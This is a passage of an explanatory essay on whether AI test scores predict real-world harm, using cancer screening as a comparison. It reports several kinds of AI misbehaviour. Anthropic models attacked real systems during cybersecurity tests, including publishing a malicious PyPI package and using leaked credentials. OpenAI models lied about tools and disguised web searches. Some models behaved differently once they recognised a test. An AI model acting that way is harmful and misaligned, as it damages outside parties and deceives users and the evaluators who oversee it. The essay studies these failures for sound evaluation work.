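The better-looking notes may also have exaggerated the improvement in care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 patient visits at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan, read a model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. (A software error spoiled the random order at first, so the doctors' ratings cover only 491 visits.)

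The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University doctors who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed that the revised treatments were no more appropriate than the original ones. A model can make a plan fit the notes better, but the notes leave out any symptom the health worker missed. Even when the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the doctors had recorded, its advice improved only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

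The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Human review, a common safeguard against bad AI advice, filtered out very little here. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that doctors answering medical benchmark questions also struggled to filter out bad advice, though the model's help made them more accurate overall.

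### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

The laboratory trial that surprised Parry and colleagues' forecasters, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is the largest of its kind. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters and included o3, which had matched the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

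Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three main tasks. We can learn little about the size of the effect from only nine successes. The success rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

People with AI did better on other measures. In four of the five tasks, more people succeeded with AI than without it, and the same was true for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they planned after the trial, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

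The forecasters gave novices a 27% chance of success with AI and 12% without it, a ratio of 2.25. Both percentages were far too high, but the ratio is within the trial's interval. The trial therefore shows that the work was harder for novices than experts thought, but it doesn't rule out that AI doubles their chances.

#### Larger gains on computer tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices models of the same generation but tested them on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17%, or 3.4 times as many correct answers. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which is always larger than the ratio of percentages when accuracy rises. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without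 AI scored 22.2%.

The evidence is weaker than that interval suggests. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order.

Models working alone often did better on these tests than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, models scored 49% alone and novices using them scored 25%. Part of the uplift in such a study comes from people passing on a model's answers, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In a laboratory, by contrast, someone still has to carry out the work.

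On one test, the short-answer part of Humanity's Last Exam, novices working with AI did better than either novices or models alone. They scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model. This could mean people add something on open-ended questions, but a few participants had found the exam's questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early.

The two studies used similar models, so a single score couldn't have predicted both results. Some of Hong and colleagues' findings may help explain the difference. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. The models often gave wrong details for one of the tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at the only task with enough successes to check.

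### Software developers

Opinions about uplift have changed faster for programming than for any other task. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the results from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

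| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The interval around the measured increase in time runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also report early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on some of the same projects, often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests that the projects require. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count that as a success, but a developer would still have to add what was missing.

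*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite in a trial at Google. The 96 engineers were given the same task, and those with AI took about 21% less time, with a wide margin of error. The AI tools were older than METR's, so the difference in results probably comes from the work rather than the tools. METR's developers knew their projects extremely well and had to meet strict standards, which left less for AI to add.

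#### Why METR changed its trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 6% time saving for the whole group, with different analyses giving 5% to 25%.

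METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI.

Leaving a single task out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total time by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit.

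Timing tasks had also become harder because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy. METR is therefore considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, using set tasks, and assigning AI use by developer instead of by task. The last change would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to join.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but depend on people's own estimates. In a METR survey from early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Such answers aren't reliable enough to show how large the gain is, because the developers in the first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But together with the second trial, the survey suggests that the slowdown measured in early 2025 no longer holds.

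### AI in breast screening

Radiologists now use AI to read mammograms, so the same question arises in cancer screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of how well AI reads mammograms on its own. Given one woman with cancer and one without, the AI gives the higher score to the woman with cancer about 89% of the time. But in a new screening programme, that figure could be anywhere from 73% to 96%.

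The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI and radiologists together. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The table combines its results, as given by HealthDay and the medical reference service epocrates, with detection rates from an expert panel's statement, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

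| | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, a benefit that doesn't depend on any surrogate. The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

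Whether finding the extra cancers helps patients is less clear. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed in the two years after screening, fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found after those two years, or never. The extra cancers also account for most of the rise in sensitivity. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, because every cancer that screening finds counts as a success.

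The expert panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But overdiagnosed cancers would also tend to be small and contained. Interval cancers are better evidence, and ecancer reports that women in the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the two years after screening. This measure is close to late-stage incidence but leaves out advanced cancers found by the screening itself.

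No trial of AI in mammography, including MASAI, has reported results on deaths. MASAI's evidence about lives saved is therefore about as limited as NHS-Galleri's, though its result was more favourable.

### Would newer models do better?

Developers have since surpassed the models in all these trials. How much that matters depends on what limited the results.

Some of the shortfall came from the models' own mistakes, which newer models make less often. The developers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Hong and colleagues similarly warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current AI could do. Their trial also measured the average novice, but the risk may depend more on a few unusually capable people.

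In Bean and colleagues' trial, better medical knowledge could have helped very little, because the models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. The failures came from what people told the model and what they did with its answer. The Kenyan clinicians who ignored good warnings had the same problem. A newer model could still help by asking about missing symptoms or giving one clear recommendation, but a higher exam score isn't evidence that it does either. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would narrow or widen the gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with real users.

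Upgrading a mammography AI improved its scores mostly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* ran two versions of the AI from MASAI on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

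The way people use AI is changing as the models change. The novices in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, whereas many of METR's developers now build their working day around it. When an AI agent carries out a whole task alone, nobody has to describe the problem to it or choose among its suggestions, so the losses in these trials don't apply.

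## Do tests of a model's behaviour predict what it does after release?

A model can cause harm through what it tends to do as well as through what it can do. It may comply with a dangerous request, deceive a user or take reckless actions as an agent. Developers test for these tendencies before release, and OpenAI has compared its forecasts of how often its models would misbehave with what they did after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two of the measured rate, but the forecasts covered fairly common kinds of misbehaviour in familiar conditions.

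### How much a clean test can hide

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 prompts and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of it passing all 1,000 would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If people use the model 10 million times a day, a rate of 0.3% means 30,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence, the testers would need about 30 million prompts with no failures. These limits hold only if the test prompts resemble what people really ask.

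An average score also doesn't show whether failures are spread across many prompts or concentrated on a few. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used the answers to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

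| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 | The same, if every try were equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% | 53% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the single-try score raised to the 16th power. The real results are better because a model gets some questions wrong nearly every time and most questions right every time. The single-try score doesn't show this clustering, and it can rank models differently from the real results, as it does for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon.

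These figures overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. The exam measures ability, but repetition also matters in tests of what a model tends to do. If a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

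### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a prompt by running it many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that looks safe after one try may have a probability of one in a million. The researchers measured these probabilities for a small set of prompts and used the highest ones to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

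Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly that of the worst prompt among n. The forecast assumes that:

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−c)

The constants C and c come from the ten worst prompts in the test. On a suitable scale, the formula is a straight line, which the researchers extend beyond their data. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces −ln p by a third:

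| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly find nothing here, but the trend suggests a real problem at 100,000 prompts.

The formula is based on a result from extreme value statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation probabilities follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The forecast could fail if a few unusual prompts elicit the behaviour far more often than the rest, because a small test might not include any of them.

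To check the method, the researchers had an AI model write up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they predicted from 900 prompts to 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error across all of them was about fiftyfold. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

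Most of these checks used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller check on complete answers, the method predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

The largest jump that Jones and colleagues tried was about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 tests to 10 million uses a day is a ten-thousandfold jump. They also drew the test prompts and the larger set from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and people trying to misuse a model change their approach when it fails.

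### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI makes its tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. Its researchers published an early version of this approach in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports tests of it on several GPT-5 model releases. The researchers took users' conversations with the existing model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. An AI grader then counted how many of the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers used the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

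The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The researchers revised these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the measured rates.

| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
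| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the releases. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search.

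Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and measured misbehaviour rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Rates also often change little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. In the comparison that Williams and colleagues had planned in advance, the simulation was no better overall than that assumption. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

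The simulation did beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can identify them before release, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on them.

#### Hard prompts and ordinary ones

It is fairer to compare the simulation with the test OpenAI already used, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. All four models had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test couldn't have registered any change, but the measured rate in use went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to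 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. These rates are low enough that chance could explain some of the changes.

Hard prompts are also a poor guide to how common a problem is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model broke the company's harassment policy on about 18% of the hard prompts. OpenAI used replayed conversations to estimate a rate of 0.056% in ordinary use, about 300 times lower, before counting other safeguards. The case-control study of Galleri also used an unrepresentative sample. Hard prompts are still useful for testing whether a model resists determined misuse, which a sample of ordinary conversations would rarely include.

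#### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the replay, not from a change in what users asked. The replay caused most of the largest errors, partly because web searches and other tools didn't work as they do in the real product. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI can probably fix much of the replay error, but in its GPT-5.5 system card it still warned of "significant biases" in some estimates.

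Misbehaviour rates also change after release. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next, although OpenAI sometimes adjusted its models' instructions during that time. A single forecast can't match a rate that keeps changing, so OpenAI may predict more accurately by replaying only the most recent conversations.

Outside researchers can't access these conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for a rough check on a company's claims.

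Agents are harder to replay, because one task can involve hundreds of actions on files and networks that have since changed. OpenAI has another AI model, with access to the original records and code, imitate the results of those actions. When a third model had to pick the real record from a pair, it did no better than guessing, choosing the imitation 49.5% of the time. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares the two models in the same simulation and doesn't measure how often either misbehaves in customers' hands.

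Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, a problem just below that limit would occur almost 50 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest that combining replayed conversations with a method like that of Jones and colleagues might detect rarer failures. The combination would still miss failures that arise only when people use a new model in new ways.

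### When a model recognises the test

An AI model can behave differently because it recognises a test, a problem with no equivalent in cancer screening. To measure how easily a model can recognise tests, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

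A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or behave differently when it does. But *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. The research group Apollo Research found more of this awareness when it tested GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" (quoted in Transformer, an AI news site).

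If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will misbehave more in use than it did in testing. Evaluators could correct for this difference if it were constant, but they can't assume that it is, because newer models may recognise tests more often.

### Tests that reached real systems

A model can also misbehave because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find hidden information on a target machine. The instructions described a fictional scenario without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

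In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated.

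Anthropic at first accepted such statements. Its July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite plenty of contrary evidence. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

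Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the same model also took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

#### What the earlier tests missed

Anthropic's checks before release had found milder recklessness and biased reasoning, but no misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave conflicting clues about whether it was real and could not be solved within the rules.

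The tests also gave little help in deciding which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic had trained one version on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting around a legitimate obstacle. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

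After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises with similar conditions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models' lower rates suggest progress, but the percentages are hard to interpret because the AI running each exercise actively tried to provoke misbehaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also described at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct in these exercises but had been wrong in the incidents.

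The rate depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other internal work and found no others as serious as the four incidents, which involved seven runs. That is one run in about 70 million, but few of those records would have given a model the same opportunity. Six of the seven runs came from about 141,000 records in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, which is a rate of one in about 24,000. In the simulated exercises, most of Mythos 5's runs were harmful. None of these figures gives the rate after release, because nobody knows how often ordinary use creates such conditions. Released models also have safeguards that were switched off in these tests, and Anthropic found that its filters for cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it examined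 most closely.

Tests built from known failures can still help developers prevent them. After incidents with a long-running agent, OpenAI paused its internal use and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is better evidence that the score is a useful surrogate than a correlation across models would be, because OpenAI changed the score and then saw behaviour change. But OpenAI also made other changes to its safety system, so better test results may not explain all of the improvement.

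## What should be required before an AI test score counts as a forecast of harm?

A test score should count as a forecast of harm only if the people using it can explain how the score leads to harm, give evidence for each step and say what result would prove them wrong. Galleri's modellers did some of this, which is why NHS-Galleri could show that the first step in their reasoning was wrong. Some differences between AI and cancer screening make it unreasonable to demand the evidence that screening researchers expect, while others make a score alone even less reliable than a cancer test's accuracy.

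### Evidence that AI researchers can't get

Severe AI harms may be rare or have no precedent, so nobody can compare scores with catastrophes the way Rebolj and colleagues compared late-stage cancer with deaths across 57 trials. Screening researchers have a milder version of this problem with new kinds of tests. Sasieni and colleagues point out that once there are enough trials to validate a surrogate for a new kind of screening, there are also enough to show directly whether the screening saves lives. They therefore propose checking each causal step separately. AI researchers can do the same, and for harms that are common enough to count, such as fraud and ransomware, they can also compare scores with outcomes.

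Researchers can't randomise deliberate harm either, but they can randomise harmless tasks that resemble one step towards it, as Hong and colleagues did with laboratory work. Volunteers may be less determined than attackers, though. Researchers can also randomise protection. For example, a developer introducing a new fraud filter in stages could choose at random which accounts get it first, then compare how many accounts in each group investigators later link to scams. That would measure an effect on real crime without taking protection away from anyone.

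AI develops so quickly that a year-long study of a single model would be out of date before it ended. Developers describe a new model's abilities and risks in a report called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The relationship between scores and outcomes may last longer than a model does, but it can change too, as it did in advanced bowel cancer when new treatments arrived.

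Frequent releases also give researchers more chances to check their forecasts. OpenAI compared 60 forecasts with measured rates across three releases, while NHS-Galleri took about five years to test one main prediction. Rapid change is therefore a reason to run several short studies instead of one long one.

### How people respond to scores

The lesson from screening is stronger for AI, because developers can train a model to do well on a test, whereas tumours don't change when a company publishes one. An AI score can therefore improve while the ability or tendency it is supposed to measure stays the same, even if nobody intends to cheat. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that when many developers try to improve on the same benchmark, they gradually select methods that suit that benchmark. Test questions can also end up in training data. When researchers wrote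 new questions like those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on them than on the originals.

If questions about dangerous abilities leak into a model's training data, its score will make it look more dangerous than it is. If a developer trains a model on the situations in a safety test, the score may make it look safer than it is, which is usually the worse mistake. Keeping some questions secret and writing new ones helps prevent both errors.

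A score can also lead people to prevent the harm it predicts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, so OpenAI strengthened the model's protections. According to OpenAI, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The definition doesn't specify how much damage would result. If no major attack follows, the protections may have worked, or the danger may always have been small. A screening trial can distinguish between such explanations because it has a control group.

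Developers can partly solve this problem by forecasting each step. Suppose a developer predicts that 200 accounts a month will ask for help with an attack, and that its filters will stop 95% of them, leaving 10. The developer can count the accounts that ask, and investigators can check a random sample of the conversations that the filters let through. If 2,000 accounts ask in a month, the first step of the forecast was ten times too low, even if nobody carries out an attack.

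### Warnings need less evidence than reassurance

In screening, the new test needs justifying, whereas in AI the release of a new model does. If the evidence for a screening test is weak, health services can decline to offer it and spare healthy people the scans, biopsies and operations that follow false alarms. A high score on a test of an AI model's dangerous abilities is a warning, and if the warning is wrong, the result is an unnecessary safeguard or a delay.

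A safeguard that would prevent a harm is worth paying for if:

probability of the harm × size of the harm > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and would prevent an attack that does £10 billion of damage. It is worth the money if the chance of such an attack is more than 0.1% a year. Fairly weak evidence can justify paying for it, because the evidence only has to make a probability of 0.1% plausible. To justify going without it, a developer needs good evidence that the probability is lower. A model's failure on a few hundred test tasks can't provide that evidence, and expert opinion may not either. In the survey of forecasters described earlier, estimates of the risk of a large outbreak differed by a factor of 200 or more.

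OpenAI has used language that fits this reasoning. It announced that, given its test results and experts' assessments, it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities. That is a much weaker claim than saying a model has them, but it can be enough to justify precautions.

False alarms still harm legitimate users. Anthropic says that the biological abilities that could help someone make a weapon can also help researchers develop medical treatments, and that the two uses are often hard to tell apart. Its filters for Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use, also block some harmless cybersecurity work. If developers treat every uncertain result as a danger, they will keep restricting legitimate users with precautions that may not be necessary.

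### The argument from delay

Nitzan Rosenfeld, who commented on NHS-Galleri for the Science Media Centre, accepts that in theory only a long randomised trial that counts deaths can reliably evaluate an early-detection test. But he says such a trial "would take close to two decades", by which time the test would probably be obsolete and patterns of disease and treatment might have changed. UKCTOCS took about that long. Its first participants joined in 2001, and its final results on deaths came out in 2021. If a test does save lives, people who could have benefited will die during the wait.

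The argument is even stronger for AI, because developers replace models within months and, if the feared outcome is a catastrophe, there is no outcome evidence until it happens. Regulators would act too late if they ignored every warning until someone had proved that the score predicted harm. Developers could never release a model if they first had to prove it safe with real-world outcomes, since only a release produces those outcomes.

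People therefore have to decide before they know the outcome, but that doesn't make a surrogate more accurate, and acting on a poor one can do harm. The geneticist Richard Houlston, who commented on the same trial, saw no evidence to justify offering Galleri to a whole population. He warned that doing so would take scans and biopsies away from patients with symptoms. Rosenfeld himself calls the trial's design a compromise and says valid doubts would have remained even if late-stage cancers had fallen as planned.

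Forecasters have options between waiting twenty years and relying on a model's assumptions. NHS-Galleri found errors in the first step of the screening models long before anyone could count deaths. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, each novice worked for only eight weeks, and the results showed that forecasters had expected about five times as many novices to succeed with AI as actually did. OpenAI can compare its forecasts with real conversations soon after each release. None of these studies measured the final harm, but all of them found mistakes that the researchers or other forecasters could correct.

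Sasieni and colleagues suggest rules for making decisions along the way. If a trial shows a significant fall in late-stage cancer and the likely benefits justify the costs and harms, a health service could start a pilot programme while researchers continue to count deaths. To count as a "go", the trial would need:

- a statistically significant fall in either late-stage cancer or predicted deaths, and
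- at least weak evidence of a fall in both, meaning that chance alone would produce each result less than one time in five.

A "no-go" would require one of two results:

- the margin of error for late-stage cancer excludes any fall, or
- it excludes the fall that the trial was designed to detect, and the margin for predicted deaths excludes any benefit.

NHS-Galleri doesn't qualify as a "go", because it found slightly more late-stage cancers in the tested group. Its margin of error rules out the 20% fall its designers thought most likely but allows for a small one, so it would be a "no-go" only if predicted deaths also showed no sign of benefit. Agreeing on such rules before a trial would make it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result afterwards.

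An AI developer can run something like a pilot by releasing a model to a limited group first. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1. A limited release can reveal reckless behaviour or weak filters, but it can't show how often criminals would misuse the model, because vetting is meant to keep them out.

### Seven requirements

How much evidence a score needs depends on its use. A developer who adds a safeguard because a score is high needs only a plausible route from the ability to serious harm. A developer who says that the risk is low, or puts a number on it, is making a forecast and should meet seven requirements:

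1. Name each link between the score and the harm.
2. State the evidence for each link, and admit where there is none.
3. Vary the assumptions as well as the inputs.
4. Publish a prediction before the result is known.
5. Measure at least one intermediate outcome.
6. Track harm after release.
7. Disclose who built the risk model, who paid for it and who controlled publication.

Naming each link between a test score and harm shows where evidence is missing. For a cyberattack, the links might be that a model that solves test puzzles can also help a real attacker, that this help leads to more successful attacks, and that those attacks cause financial losses. Evidence for one link doesn't support the others. For instance, testing the model on more puzzles wouldn't show how many criminals can use it well.

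Varying an assumption can be simple. In the earlier invented example, AI raised criminals' success rate from 2% to 6%, which added £20 million of damage a year. If only half of the improvement seen in tests carries over to real attacks, the success rate rises to 4% and the extra damage is £10 million a year. A safeguard that costs £15 million a year is worth buying only if at least three quarters of the improvement carries over. Publishing that threshold would let critics argue about the assumption that matters most.

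A useful prediction includes a quantity, a date and a margin of error. The forecast behind NHS-Galleri was specific enough for everyone to see that the result differed from it. A developer could predict the rate of a certain kind of misbehaviour in the first month after release, or how many novices will complete a laboratory task with a model's help. The developer should also say in advance how it would revise its risk estimate if the prediction failed.

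The intermediate outcome should come from a different kind of evidence than the original test, because a second benchmark may repeat the weaknesses of the first. A randomised trial with users or a comparison with real conversations can reveal problems that benchmarks miss, such as people leaving out important symptoms or ignoring good advice.

After release, developers need to count opportunities for harm as well as incidents, because ten incidents in 1,000 uses imply a much higher risk than ten in 10 million. Developers should also record near misses, because waiting for the worst outcome would take too long.

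Disclosure helps readers decide which assumptions to check, though it doesn't make a model accurate. GRAIL funded the Galleri models, and AI developers similarly run many of the tests of their own models, as is usual. Both have good access to data and a financial interest in the result.

### What existing rules cover

Medical researchers already have reporting rules for surrogates. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) list nine things to include in the plan for a trial whose main outcome is a surrogate. Researchers should name the outcome the surrogate stands for, explain why they chose that surrogate over others, and give the evidence that it is valid in the same setting. They should also say how they will later check the real outcome, and whether a trial of that size and length can detect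 harms.

Another item covers whether the researchers will tell participants that the trial relies on a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues couldn't find a published plan that did this, so they adapted one as an example.

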